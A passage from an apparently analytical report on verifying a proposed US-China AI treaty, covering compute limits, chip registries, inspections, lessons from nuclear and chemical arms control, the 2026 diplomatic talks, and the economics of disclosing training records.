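| Keeping chips together or networking them | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only in declared facilities |

The ban would apply to many ordinary models. Solar Open 2's main run, at an estimated 1.08 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, would just exceed its limit. The technical body could allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Further training has a separate limit because developers have already published the weights of many larger models, and published weights cannot be withdrawn.

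The limit on clusters supports the limits on training. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, so people with small clusters could start a forbidden run but would struggle to finish it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals.

For a run that needs approval, the developer would submit its code, data and estimated FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and it could use only methods on an approved list. Declared data centres would also accept continuous monitoring through inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, and replay. If the technical body couldn't verify what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

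Each state would have 120 days to find and register all its clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents. An appendix to the draft agreement gives a slower expected timeline, in which authorities find clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, above 1,000 by the tenth day and above 100 by the hundredth, but take up to two years to find the rest.

When the Executive Council calls a challenge inspection, the state concerned must give access within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. Inspectors may carry out at most 20 such inspections a year in any one country, so visiting all 137 American cryptocurrency mines would take about seven years. They would therefore depend heavily on satellite images and tips to choose the right sites.

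A state that refuses access breaks the agreement. The Executive Council can respond by demanding extra monitoring, requiring the state to give up its chips, or calling for sanctions. As a last resort, members may take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware. A state that leaves the treaty must first give up its covered chips and remains subject to the same actions.

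These procedures are weakest against the two most important members, the United States and China. Initially, they alone make up the Executive Council, which decides by consensus, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. However, a member with credible evidence of a violation can take a Protective Action without prior approval. A dispute between the two could therefore move quickly from a blocked inspection to threats of force.

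### Secrets and power

Governments may fear that inspectors will steal secrets. The draft forbids inspectors from removing data or storage devices, lets the inspected state approve the members of a challenge team, and allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites such as military data centres. Allowing less intrusive checks is risky, because a state planning to cheat would probably choose a military site.

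The draft's rules on sharing information also conflict. The technical body may request copies of a model, including the finished one, and must pass all compliance-related information to Washington and Beijing. Yet the draft also includes a promise that states won't gain access to models they did not train. Negotiators would have to decide which rule takes priority. A trusted cluster would avoid much of the problem, but the technology is not ready.

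A register of nearly all AI chips would also give its keepers great power, especially if the chips had remote off-switches, which MIRI's draft permits. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any enforcement action and would monitor only large-scale computing, while MIRI's draft covers clusters as small as 17 chips. MIRI admits that governments could abuse the draft's powers, but argues that uncontrolled development could leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people. This argument will persuade only readers who think superintelligence may come soon, and others may prefer rules that exempt small users.

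### Smaller sites and cheaper training

Scher and Thiergart warn that a developer could split a large training run across several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each, and that a ban on large runs would encourage cheaters to do this. They therefore recommend tracking chips rather than buildings, since a missing chip leaves a gap in the registry wherever it goes.

The draft closes the legal loophole by treating chips that work together as one cluster, even if they are in different places. Someone trying to cheat with 10,000 chips in groups of 16 would then need 625 sites, each with its own power supply and people who might reveal the cheating. For declared chips, Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the speed of connections between groups of, say, 128 chips, because training sends far more data between groups than inference does.

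Falling compute needs are harder to deal with. The draft agreement cites 2024 research that found better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third of the previous year's amount. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 after two years and 1,200 after four, with the same training time. The site would shrink from one that satellites can easily find to one that looks like a hotel. Faster chips would shrink it further. Algorithmic progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, alone was worth roughly two years of progress.

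MIRI proposes restricting research on better training methods, more efficient chips and training across scattered sites. States would check compliance by interviewing researchers, monitoring their employment and placing auditors in some organisations. MIRI estimates that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for intelligence services to follow many of them. But it accepts that a few people with ordinary computers might go unnoticed.

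The head of the technical body could also lower the limits immediately for 30 days, after which the Executive Council would have to agree. A lower limit helps only if inspectors can find the smaller sites it covers. *How to Catch a GPU* expects that search to fail before tracking new chips or monitoring declared ones does.

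## How far does experience with arms control apply?

Rival states have let each other's inspectors work beside their weapons factories before. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States kept thirty inspectors outside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk for thirteen years. They checked every truck leaving the plant to make sure it wasn't carrying a banned missile, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari begin with this case in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* when they ask which lessons from earlier treaties could apply to an AI treaty. The inspectors at Votkinsk needed to know only what left the factory, not how it built its missiles. A data centre is harder to monitor this way because its operator can send out a finished model over a cable.

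### What inspectors checked, and by what right

The 1991 START treaty and the later New START limited long-range nuclear weapons. Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged lists of their missiles and bombers, with an identifying number for each, and could carry out up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile, the hosts covered its warheads to hide their design, and the inspectors counted the covered objects. These exchanges and inspections have ended. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and New START expired in February 2026.

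The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material and let the agency verify it. Inspectors measure the material, then use seals and cameras to check that nobody moves it. After the 1991 Gulf War, the agency discovered that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from it. Member states responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places, but only in states that accept it.

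The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five nuclear powers it recognises, including the United States and China, to accept IAEA inspections. They choose which civilian sites to open to inspectors. An AI treaty would therefore require both countries to accept the kind of inspections that the IAEA can demand only of other states.

Even where the IAEA has a legal right to inspect, it depends on the state to let it in. The agency has had no access to Iran's key nuclear sites since June 2025, when Israel and the United States attacked some of them (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). In June 2026, its head, Rafael Grossi, expected inspections to resume under an interim deal between Washington and Tehran (Pandey, *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*, 2026). But in September, Iran replied that routine inspections were impossible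 while it was under attack (Press TV, Iranian state media, *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression*, 2026). In late October, Grossi was still asking for access.

EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency's last estimate of Iran's enriched uranium, 440.9 kilograms, dates from 13 June 2025, and that the agency can't establish how much there is now or where it is. A similar gap in an AI treaty would do more damage. In sixteen months without inspectors, a state with 100,000 H100 chips could complete nearly five of the 100-day frontier runs described earlier.

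The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is the closest precedent for inspecting private companies. Its roughly 100 inspectors visit civilian chemical plants as well as weapons sites, because many industrial chemicals also have military uses. Any member can request a challenge inspection of another, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop it only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. MIRI's draft AI treaty has a much weaker inspection right, because either the United States or China could block an inspection alone.

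No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have tended not to use such rights against violators backed by a great power. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger AI inspections automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. An automatic trigger would help with smaller states. In a treaty between the United States and China, however, the suspect would itself be a great power and could still refuse to admit inspectors.

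### Weighing plutonium and counting chips

The IAEA looks for missing nuclear material in much the same way as a chip registry would look for missing chips. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes the procedure. The operator of a nuclear plant measures all its material and reports the type, quantity, form and location. The agency then compares this report with earlier ones and with its own measurements. It calculates

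unaccounted material = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

To interpret the result, the agency has to decide how much missing material matters and how quickly it must detect the loss. It defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a nuclear bomb. It bases its goals for timely detection on how long the state would need to turn the material into a weapon.

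| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

Iran had enriched the 440.9 kilograms up to 60%. At 60%, the stockpile contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

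The balance is rarely zero, because every measurement has some error. Suppose a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel starts the year with 500 kilograms, adds 8,000, ships 7,900 and measures 560 at the end. The balance is 40 kilograms short, which is five significant quantities. But if the standard error is 1% of the plutonium added, or 80 kilograms, a shortfall of that size could easily be measurement error. For inspectors to detect 95% of diversions with a false alarm rate of 5%, the loss has to be about 3.3 times the standard error, or 263 kilograms in this example, which is enough for 33 bombs.

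The compute ledger has the same weakness, because a fixed percentage error can hide more compute in a larger programme. The IAEA has managed this problem for decades by adding seals, cameras and more frequent inspections, so imprecise accounts alone are not a reason to give up on compute accounting.

Chips are easier to count than plutonium, which collects in pipes and dissolves in acid. They come in whole numbers and have serial numbers, so a registry could in principle balance exactly. It is harder to set an equivalent of the significant quantity and the detection goal. Take the 5,000 missing chips from the registry example. If they were H100s running at 40% of maximum speed, they would together perform 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second:

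- 10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (2 × 10<sup>18</sup>) = 5 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds, or 58 days
- 10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (2 × 10<sup>18</sup>) = 5 × 10<sup>5</sup> seconds, or 6 days

MIRI's draft treaty bans new training runs above the smaller figure but requires states to update their registers only every 90 days. By the IAEA's logic, the register alone would be far too slow, so the verifier would need continuous monitoring to detect the loss early enough.

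The amount of plutonium in a bomb changes little from one decade to the next, but the compute needed for a given level of AI ability keeps falling, so negotiators would have to keep revising the compute threshold.

Nuclear work also leaves traces. Enriching uranium releases particles that inspectors can find years later. In 2003, the IAEA found them at an Iranian workshop, Kalaye Electric, even though Iran had renovated the building before it let inspectors take samples. But a chip used for a month on a forbidden training run looks the same afterward as one used for weather forecasting.

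An inspector who doubts a measurement of plutonium can weigh it again, but nobody can measure last month's chip-hours unless a device recorded them at the time. Seals are also less useful for AI, because a server behind an intact seal can still train a model, while sealed plutonium stays as it was. An AI treaty would therefore depend on snapshots of model weights, power meters or network taps to record past activity, some of which inspectors can infer from the material itself in the nuclear case.

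Finished models can't be tracked with a material balance, because copying a model leaves the original in place, whereas plutonium that leaves one store has to be somewhere else. Even the largest version of Llama 3.1 fits on an ordinary hard drive. Inspectors who watch a state delete a forbidden model can't tell whether it has kept another copy. Accounting can help limit who can train large models, but not who possesses one afterwards.

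### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed visits to the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union had offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers came from political judgments about how much uncertainty each government could accept and how much spying the inspections would allow, not from seismology.

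Technical evidence could do little to settle how many inspections were enough. Suppose seismographs recorded 50 unexplained tremors in a year, one of which was a secret test, and inspectors chose sites at random. Three inspections would have a 6% chance of finding the test, and seven would have a 14% chance. A government that feared the consequences of a single test would reject both numbers, while one that thought the Soviet Union would not risk even a small chance of exposure might accept either. The limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in MIRI's draft is the same kind of judgment.

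The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, and they never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside, but left out underground tests. A similar compromise on AI might cover very large data centres and leave out small ones.

Daley applies this history to a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each would have to declare in advance any training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it. Laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters would keep records that reveal tampering. A jointly governed secretariat would compare the records with chip inventories and request access if it suspected a violation. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a related scheme, in which cloud providers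 would check that a developer has given notice before they rent it large amounts of compute.

Such an agreement would give warning of large runs without limiting them, so each side would give up less than under a cap. Daley thinks it could interest both countries if neither expects a small lead to last, because warning reduces the harm from being surprised. But if a large enough lead in AI would bring a decisive and lasting advantage, the leader has no reason to warn anyone. Many past nuclear agreements relied on each side accepting that the other could destroy it. There may be no comparable balance in AI, and better verification can't give either side a reason to accept restraint if it doesn't already have one.

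### Patterns in the treaty record

Most of this evidence comes from single cases. Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked for broader patterns in a June 2026 analysis that grew out of a two-day research event in April. They used a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre in Uppsala of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, and sorted the mechanisms by who inspects: the parties themselves, a new organisation created by the treaty, or an existing one.

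In treaties between two states, the parties inspect each other 95% of the time, and institutions do the inspecting 4.9% of the time. In treaties with more members, institutions do it 47.4% of the time. One reason is that mutual inspection requires a separate arrangement for each state inspecting another. Two states need two arrangements, but ten would need 90. An institution's findings are also harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

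Institutions use remote monitoring, such as permanent cameras and sensors, eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. Researchers therefore suggest that an AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous monitoring of compute, with visits to investigate anything unusual. They propose a new organisation that would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use.

Ten of the mechanisms forbid interference with the other side's satellites and similar national surveillance, and seven forbid concealment from it. All 17 are in two-party treaties. A comparable clause for AI could forbid states from disguising data centres' cooling equipment, which would make the satellite searches described earlier more reliable.

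These are associations in a small sample, and a few unusual treaties could change the percentages. The database also contains only agreements that states concluded, so it can't show which inspection demands caused negotiations to fail, as such demands helped to do in 1963. The researchers set aside the question of whether China and the United States would agree to any AI treaty. If the two began with an agreement between themselves, past agreements would suggest mutual inspection rather than the new organisation the researchers recommend.

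They also identify three weaknesses in the comparison with AI. First, inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Second, the Chemical Weapons Convention's 1997 procedures still largely work, but AI abilities change every 6 to 24 months. Third, the same chips can train a medical model or one for cyberattacks, whereas sarin has no civilian use. This last contrast is only partial, because the OPCW also monitors industrial chemicals with legitimate uses. Still, a chemist can identify a substance from a sample, and nobody has an equally reliable test for a dangerous ability in an AI model.

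Krawec compares individual tools instead of whole treaties, looking for equivalents in AI development or computing of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. For each equivalent, Krawec considers whether it would be technically difficult, whether it would need several countries to cooperate, who would be willing to use it, and how soon it could start. Krawec discusses three tools in detail.

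| IAEA tool | Equivalent for AI | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of news, scientific papers, trade reports and other public material | Public database on models, companies and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reports beyond a state's legal duties | Developers publish more about compute use, incidents and outside audits | Medium |
| Complete inventory of nuclear material at a site | Confidential inventory of all hardware in a data centre | Low |

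The ratings vary with how much authority each tool requires. Independent researchers could build the database without anyone's permission. The IAEA's version searches for new material twice a day, and each analyst spends between five minutes and an hour a day checking the results. A mandatory inventory would need an international body with the power to demand it from developers, and no such body exists for AI.

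The easiest tools to implement are not necessarily the most valuable to a verifier. The easiest collects what people have already made public, and the second easiest would expand the self-attestation that developers practise now. Only the inventory would reveal missing chips. The IAEA gets much of its confidence from comparing state reports, its own inspections and public information, so a false declaration has to be consistent with all three. Krawec recommends the same combination for AI. With only public information and voluntary reports, a verifier could catch contradictions, but it would have no measurements of its own.

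### When inspections reveal too much

Daley draws the first warning for AI from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who ask why arms control is so rare. A state won't limit its weapons unless it can see that its rival is doing the same. To provide that assurance, the rival has to open its military sites, and what inspectors learn there could help their own side in a later war. Put simply, an agreement is possible only if

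access needed to detect cheating in time ≤ access the inspected state can safely allow.

If detecting cheating requires more access than a country can safely allow, no number of inspections will satisfy both sides, even if both would prefer the agreement to an arms race. AI could easily be such a case. An inspector who reads a data centre's network traffic to rule out secret training might also learn how a rival designs its models, or where its computers are vulnerable to attack. The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls this the "transparency-security tradeoff" and notes that even a data centre's location or capacity can be sensitive.

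The usual reply is that inspectors can answer a narrow question without seeing everything else. New START inspectors could count warheads while covers hid their shape. OPCW inspectors can run their chemical analyser in a mode that reports only substances relevant to the convention, which protects a company's other secrets. Amodo, which builds verification hardware, proposes applying the same principle to AI. The parties would agree on a short list of claims to check, and the developer would keep its weights, training data, customer data and unrelated equipment details secret.

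The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists several ways to do this, including the protected hardware, added meters and jointly guarded data centre described earlier. With protected hardware, both sides could review a program before it runs on one side's secret model and the other's secret test, and they would learn only the result. The Board doubts that the hardware would withstand every state's attempts to break in. New chips with built-in verification might confirm almost any property of a computation in secret, but they would take years to develop and install.

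Such checks let a state safely allow more access. The conflict remains, however, because an inspector who sees only the agreed answers is unlikely to notice a violation the negotiators didn't foresee. A state that distrusts its rival may then ask to see more.

Daley argues that AI makes this harder. Better analysis helps a verifier detect cheating from limited data, but also extract secrets from data that once seemed harmless. The inspected state then has reason to disclose less, which leaves more uncertainty. Domestic opponents of the agreement can point to that uncertainty and demand stricter inspections, which would expose still more. A technical improvement in verification could therefore make an agreement harder to reach, unless it also reduces what inspections reveal.

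Amodo cites a somewhat encouraging precedent from nuclear arms control, the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. American and Soviet scientists each measured an underground nuclear explosion at the other side's test site, which let both governments try out methods for checking a treaty limit on the size of tests. The limit took full effect in 1990, sixteen years after they had signed the treaty. A joint experiment on AI could begin with a cluster that holds no secrets, so that both countries could learn what the equipment detects and what secrets it might reveal elsewhere. But the chips and models in use would change many times during a sixteen-year delay.

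### The US-China dialogue in late 2026

At their summit in Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). In July, Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, judged that binding agreements with real force were probably not yet possible. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, recommended that each country improve safety for its own reasons and share some methods of testing models. American officials could judge from detailed discussions whether their Chinese counterparts understood a risk, but not whether China was acting on it.

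On 28 July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Willison (2026) lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei among the signatories. The letter says the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace this development (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it. The letter did not specify how pacing would work, but any version would need a way to check that competitors had slowed down too.

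Neither government has taken up the idea. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Verification is meant to solve this problem, but it could do so only if China were willing to pause.

Before the September talks, China's state television published a post that set out two conditions for discussing AI rules. The sides should separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and the United States should first show that its rules bind its own companies, including through third-party audits. The second condition gives audits of American developers some diplomatic value, but Beijing would have little reason to rely on an auditor whose access the developer can withdraw.

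At the Washington summit later that month, the two countries agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes the outcome as useful but without major breakthroughs. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents the two sides would have to report. In effect, the channel is self-attestation between governments, since each side decides what to tell the other.

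Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). At the meeting, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). They agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but in his account in AsiaOne, Bessent described no way to check this. Washington had tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips earlier that week. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

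Researchers from both countries have gone further than their governments. In their joint paper of 24 November, Shih and colleagues draw on past cooperation and examine how to turn broad goals for AI into specific, checkable claims. They discuss three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Most of the mechanisms described so far fit one of these approaches. Auditors and inspectors provide oversight, zero-knowledge proofs provide mathematical evidence, and chip firmware, meters and network taps are part of the infrastructure.

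The paper also considers how the United States and China could carry out verification research that both would trust. That work could start before any treaty. Each country would suspect that a network tap designed only by the other was a listening device, however well it worked.

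## Which guarantees hold in both settings, and which need a state's powers?

A state checking a rival's training runs needs to worry that the chipmaker, the cloud provider and the developer's staff are all lying on a government's orders, while a customer who downloads a model seldom does. But the state can make inspections a condition of an agreement, whereas the customer has to rely on whatever evidence the developer offers. The table compares eight guarantees for a developer that can refuse any request and for a hostile state that has accepted inspections but secretly intends to cheat.

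| Guarantee | Main assumption | Without compulsion | Against a hostile state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file is authentic | The signing key is safe, and the user knows whose key it is | Holds | Holds |
| The transcript leads to these weights | Forging a transcript costs more than a cheat would pay | Holds if the developer lets someone replay samples | Uncertain, because a state has the real record and can spend heavily on a forgery |
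| Stated data were used or left out | The record covers all the data | Holds for large amounts and exact wording | Doubtful even for large amounts, and weak for small ones |
| The declared run's compute is correct | The chip time is right, and the verifier knows how efficiently the chips ran | Roughly, if a cloud provider confirms the chip time | Roughly, if the verifier controls the meters |
| The model has no undisclosed ancestor | Records go back to random starting weights | Holds for copied weights, but not for training on another model's outputs | As uncertain as the transcript, and worse for outputs |
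| The developer made no other large run | The verifier knows of every chip and can check what each one did | Fails | Needs inspections, and holds only above a certain size |
| No chips are hidden | The registry is complete, and searches find what it misses | Fails | Holds for very large sites at best |
| The hardware logged honestly | The chipmaker is honest, and nobody has tampered with the chips | Good enough for most customers | Fails without physical inspections and jointly checked devices |

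A signature works in both situations, but a government could validly sign the files of a forbidden model.

Replay is the most useful check that a developer can volunteer. The procedure is the same as under a treaty, but a company is less able to defeat it than a state is. At present, a company can misdescribe its training just by writing a false sentence in a model card. If customers expected a replay, the company would have to forge a training transcript, which takes rare skills. A state that has broken a treaty can assign specialists to the forgery for months.

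Whether a claim about training data can be verified depends on how much of the data the rule covers. Baker and colleagues' scheme would cover a rule on 90% of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily a rule on all of it, because a developer could break the stricter rule with very little compute. A company can exploit this gap as easily as a state can.

A model can inherit weights from an earlier model, or it can learn from that model's outputs. Shavit describes how a prover could hide inherited weights by reporting one long run as several short ones, each claimed to start from fresh weights but actually starting from the previous run's final weights. Requiring the starting weights to be generated from a short seed, as in the scheme by Choi and colleagues, prevents this, and a cooperative developer could adopt that rule now. The rule doesn't address learning from another model's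 outputs, because a transcript doesn't show who trained the model that generated the synthetic data.

Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often pass through several stages of modification and redistribution, sometimes in different countries. Each party would have to keep a record, and a single missing one would break the chain of records.

Even an honest developer can't prove that it made no other large run, because an auditor invited into every building would still be relying on the company's own list of buildings. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) asks companies to reveal more about models that they use only internally, which a statement about a released model doesn't cover. These disclosures would reveal more runs and let outsiders look for problems that the developer had overlooked, but they wouldn't show that the list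 of models was complete.

### When silence counts as evidence

In 1981, two economists worked out when a seller's silence reveals information. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller who knows how many apples are in a box that holds up to 100. The seller may label the box "at least six apples" or leave it blank, but can't profit by lying, because the buyer can count the apples later and enforce a guarantee.

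A sensible buyer concludes that "at least six" means exactly six, since a seller with seven would have earned more by writing seven. By the same reasoning, a box with no number on it is empty. The seller can foresee this and does best by disclosing the true number. Economists call this unravelling. The sellers with the best goods disclose first, which makes buyers think worse of those who stay silent, so the next best disclose too, until nobody gains by staying silent.

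The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI companies usually limit what they share about their training data, and that this silence can conceal bad practices, such as the use of unlicensed material. If the same logic applied to AI, developers with clean training records would publish them, and customers would assume the worst about everyone else. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), which studies markets for AI systems, notes that unravelling is often incomplete elsewhere too. For example, makers of healthy food tend to volunteer nutrition labels, while makers of unhealthy food often don't.

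Innocent sellers may also have reasons to stay silent. Disclosure may cost them something, such as a secret that competitors can use, or they may have no evidence to disclose. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, treat both as a private cost *c* that the seller knows and the buyer doesn't. A seller without evidence simply has an infinite cost. If the information would make the product worth *x*, and silence fetches a price *P*, the seller discloses only if

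*x* − *c* ≥ *P*.

Buyers set *P* to the average value of the products whose sellers stay silent:

*P* = E[ *x* | *x* < *P* + *c* ].

Suppose a licence for a model is worth between $0 and $100, depending on the model's training record, and every value is equally likely. If disclosure costs every developer $20, silence fetches $20. A developer whose record is worth $40 would be left with $20 after disclosing, so it is indifferent, and everyone below $40 stays silent. The silent records are then worth $20 on average, as the buyers assumed. The same calculation works for developers without records:

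| Obstacle to disclosure | Developers with records stay silent below | Share of all developers that are silent |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0% |
| Disclosure costs $10 | $20 | 20% |
| Disclosure costs $20 | $40 | 40% |
| 5% of developers have no usable record | $18 | 22% |
| 20% of developers have no usable record | $31 | 45% |

In the last row, nearly half of the silent developers have no record to show. The rest have a poor record, which they can hide by staying silent because customers can't tell the two groups apart.

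Both obstacles are common in AI. A detailed list of training data helps competitors and may attract lawsuits, and a company that kept no checkpoints can't produce them later. Bertomeu and colleagues also show that full disclosure can survive a moderate cost if extremely bad outcomes are common enough, because sellers may pay to avoid being mistaken for one of the worst. A few scandals over backdoored models might therefore encourage more disclosure than many minor complaints about model cards.

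Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result as Grossman for a salesman who can withhold facts but can't misstate them. Milgrom states the strong assumption behind the proof, which is that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". In AI training, the equivalent statement is that the developer made no other large run. A customer can't verify this, and has no reason to infer anything from silence about a run the customer has never heard of.

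Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts, in which case the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A developer writing a two-page model card about a year-long project can do the same, even if every sentence in the card is true.

People are less suspicious than the theory requires. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest, and many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what was missing unless they got repeated feedback. Customers of AI companies rarely learn whether a claim about training was true, so they get almost no such feedback.

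A treaty can remove most of the innocent reasons for not disclosing information. It can require every party to keep records, so that no party can use a lack of records as an excuse, and a trusted cluster reduces the drawbacks of showing them. A chip registry and logged hashes also make omissions visible.

The effect on the verifier's beliefs can be large. Suppose that 5% of parties are hiding a violation. Under a treaty, 90% of them refuse a particular check, compared with 2% of honest parties. The probability that a party that refuses is hiding something is

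(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 70%.

In a market where 95% of the guilty and 80% of the innocent stay silent, the same calculation gives about 6%, barely more than before.

A treaty can also make refusal to cooperate a violation in itself. Baker and colleagues note that the nuclear non-proliferation system allows inspectors to presume a violation when a state won't cooperate, and suggest that an AI agreement could define refusal as a procedural violation. The verifier would then not have to prove what the state was hiding.

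Some refusals would remain hard to interpret. Iran has said that it can't accept routine inspections while it is under attack, and a state might say the same about a data centre used by its armed forces. When signs are ambiguous, Baker and colleagues propose starting with a request for clarification and escalating to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, and then a temporary shutdown of the computers in question or partial penalties. Under an AI treaty, these steps would have to happen quickly, since a large training run can finish in about three months.

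### What a state can order

A company's customers can compare evidence from several sources. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that the developer's log is false, a 10% chance that the cloud provider would confirm false figures, and a 10% chance that the chip's report is wrong. If these failures are independent, the chance of all three is 0.1%. But if one government can direct all three sources, a single decision could make them all false, and the chance could be close to 10%. Adding another source from the same country would hardly reduce it.

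Rival states therefore need evidence that the prover's government couldn't have arranged, such as readings from jointly built meters. Most customers can do without it, but not those who fear the developer's government, such as a defence ministry that wants to use a foreign open-weight model. The last column of the table applies to such a customer even though it doesn't face a treaty violation, and it has no right to inspect anything.

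A state can also spend more on deception than a company can. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on H100s at 40% of their maximum speed takes about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, repeating that computation to support a forgery would cost about $140 million. Few companies would pay this to hide their use of unlicensed books, but a government might pay it if it thought the forbidden model would give it a military advantage.

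Under a treaty with an accurate compute ledger, the harder part of forging a training transcript may be finding unmonitored chips to do it with. A company that publishes a transcript voluntarily doesn't have this problem, because nobody is counting its other chip-hours.

### Secrets that remain after the weights are public

Once the weights are public, the developer no longer has to worry that an auditor will steal the finished model. It may still want to protect the data, training code, settings and earlier checkpoints, which could help a competitor build the next model. In disclosure theory's terms, publishing the weights lowers *c* but doesn't bring it to zero.

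Verification can sometimes establish a fact about a training run without exposing the private information behind it. In Liu and Sharma's system, for example, a developer can keep undeclared data private, but a customer can still see from the record that the declared list is incomplete. Liu and Sharma list no guarantee that the system can certify for a model available only through an online service, because the customer has no weights to compare with the record.

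A company can also show its secrets to an auditor who is bound by contract and has no model of its own. Shavit compares the neutral clusters in the 2023 design to the secure centres where the US Census Bureau lets researchers work with confidential data. The Bureau and the researchers can rely on the same courts if someone breaks the rules. A rival state's inspector may feel a patriotic duty to copy the training method, so a treaty needs technical barriers where a company could use a confidentiality agreement.

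Open weights therefore make voluntary verification considerably easier, but under a treaty they mainly remove the need to protect the weights themselves. The developer's government may still object to revealing how its leading company trains models, how its data centres work, or what its other chips are used for.

### Fines, sanctions and warranties

A penalty deters only if the cheat thinks that someone will discover the violation. In the simplest model, a false claim doesn't pay if

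probability of discovery × penalty > gain from the false claim.

For a developer with annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum EU fine of 3% would be €600 million. If there is a 2% chance that anyone will discover a false statement about training data, the expected fine is €12 million. If random replay raised that chance to 95%, the expected fine would be €570 million, so verification would make the existing penalties a stronger deterrent without any change in the law.

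Reputation works in the same way, but it is not always enough. Baker and colleagues cite reports that leading AI companies have in some cases fallen short of their own commitments to invest in safety, or have rushed out products, but those companies still have plenty of customers.

Grossman's work suggests that a developer could volunteer another penalty, a warranty. Even if buyers can't verify quality after the sale, a warranty can cover an event they can observe. A buyer may be unable to judge how well a car was built, but can easily see that it has broken down. Grossman shows that a seller who offers less than a full warranty in this situation makes buyers suspicious.

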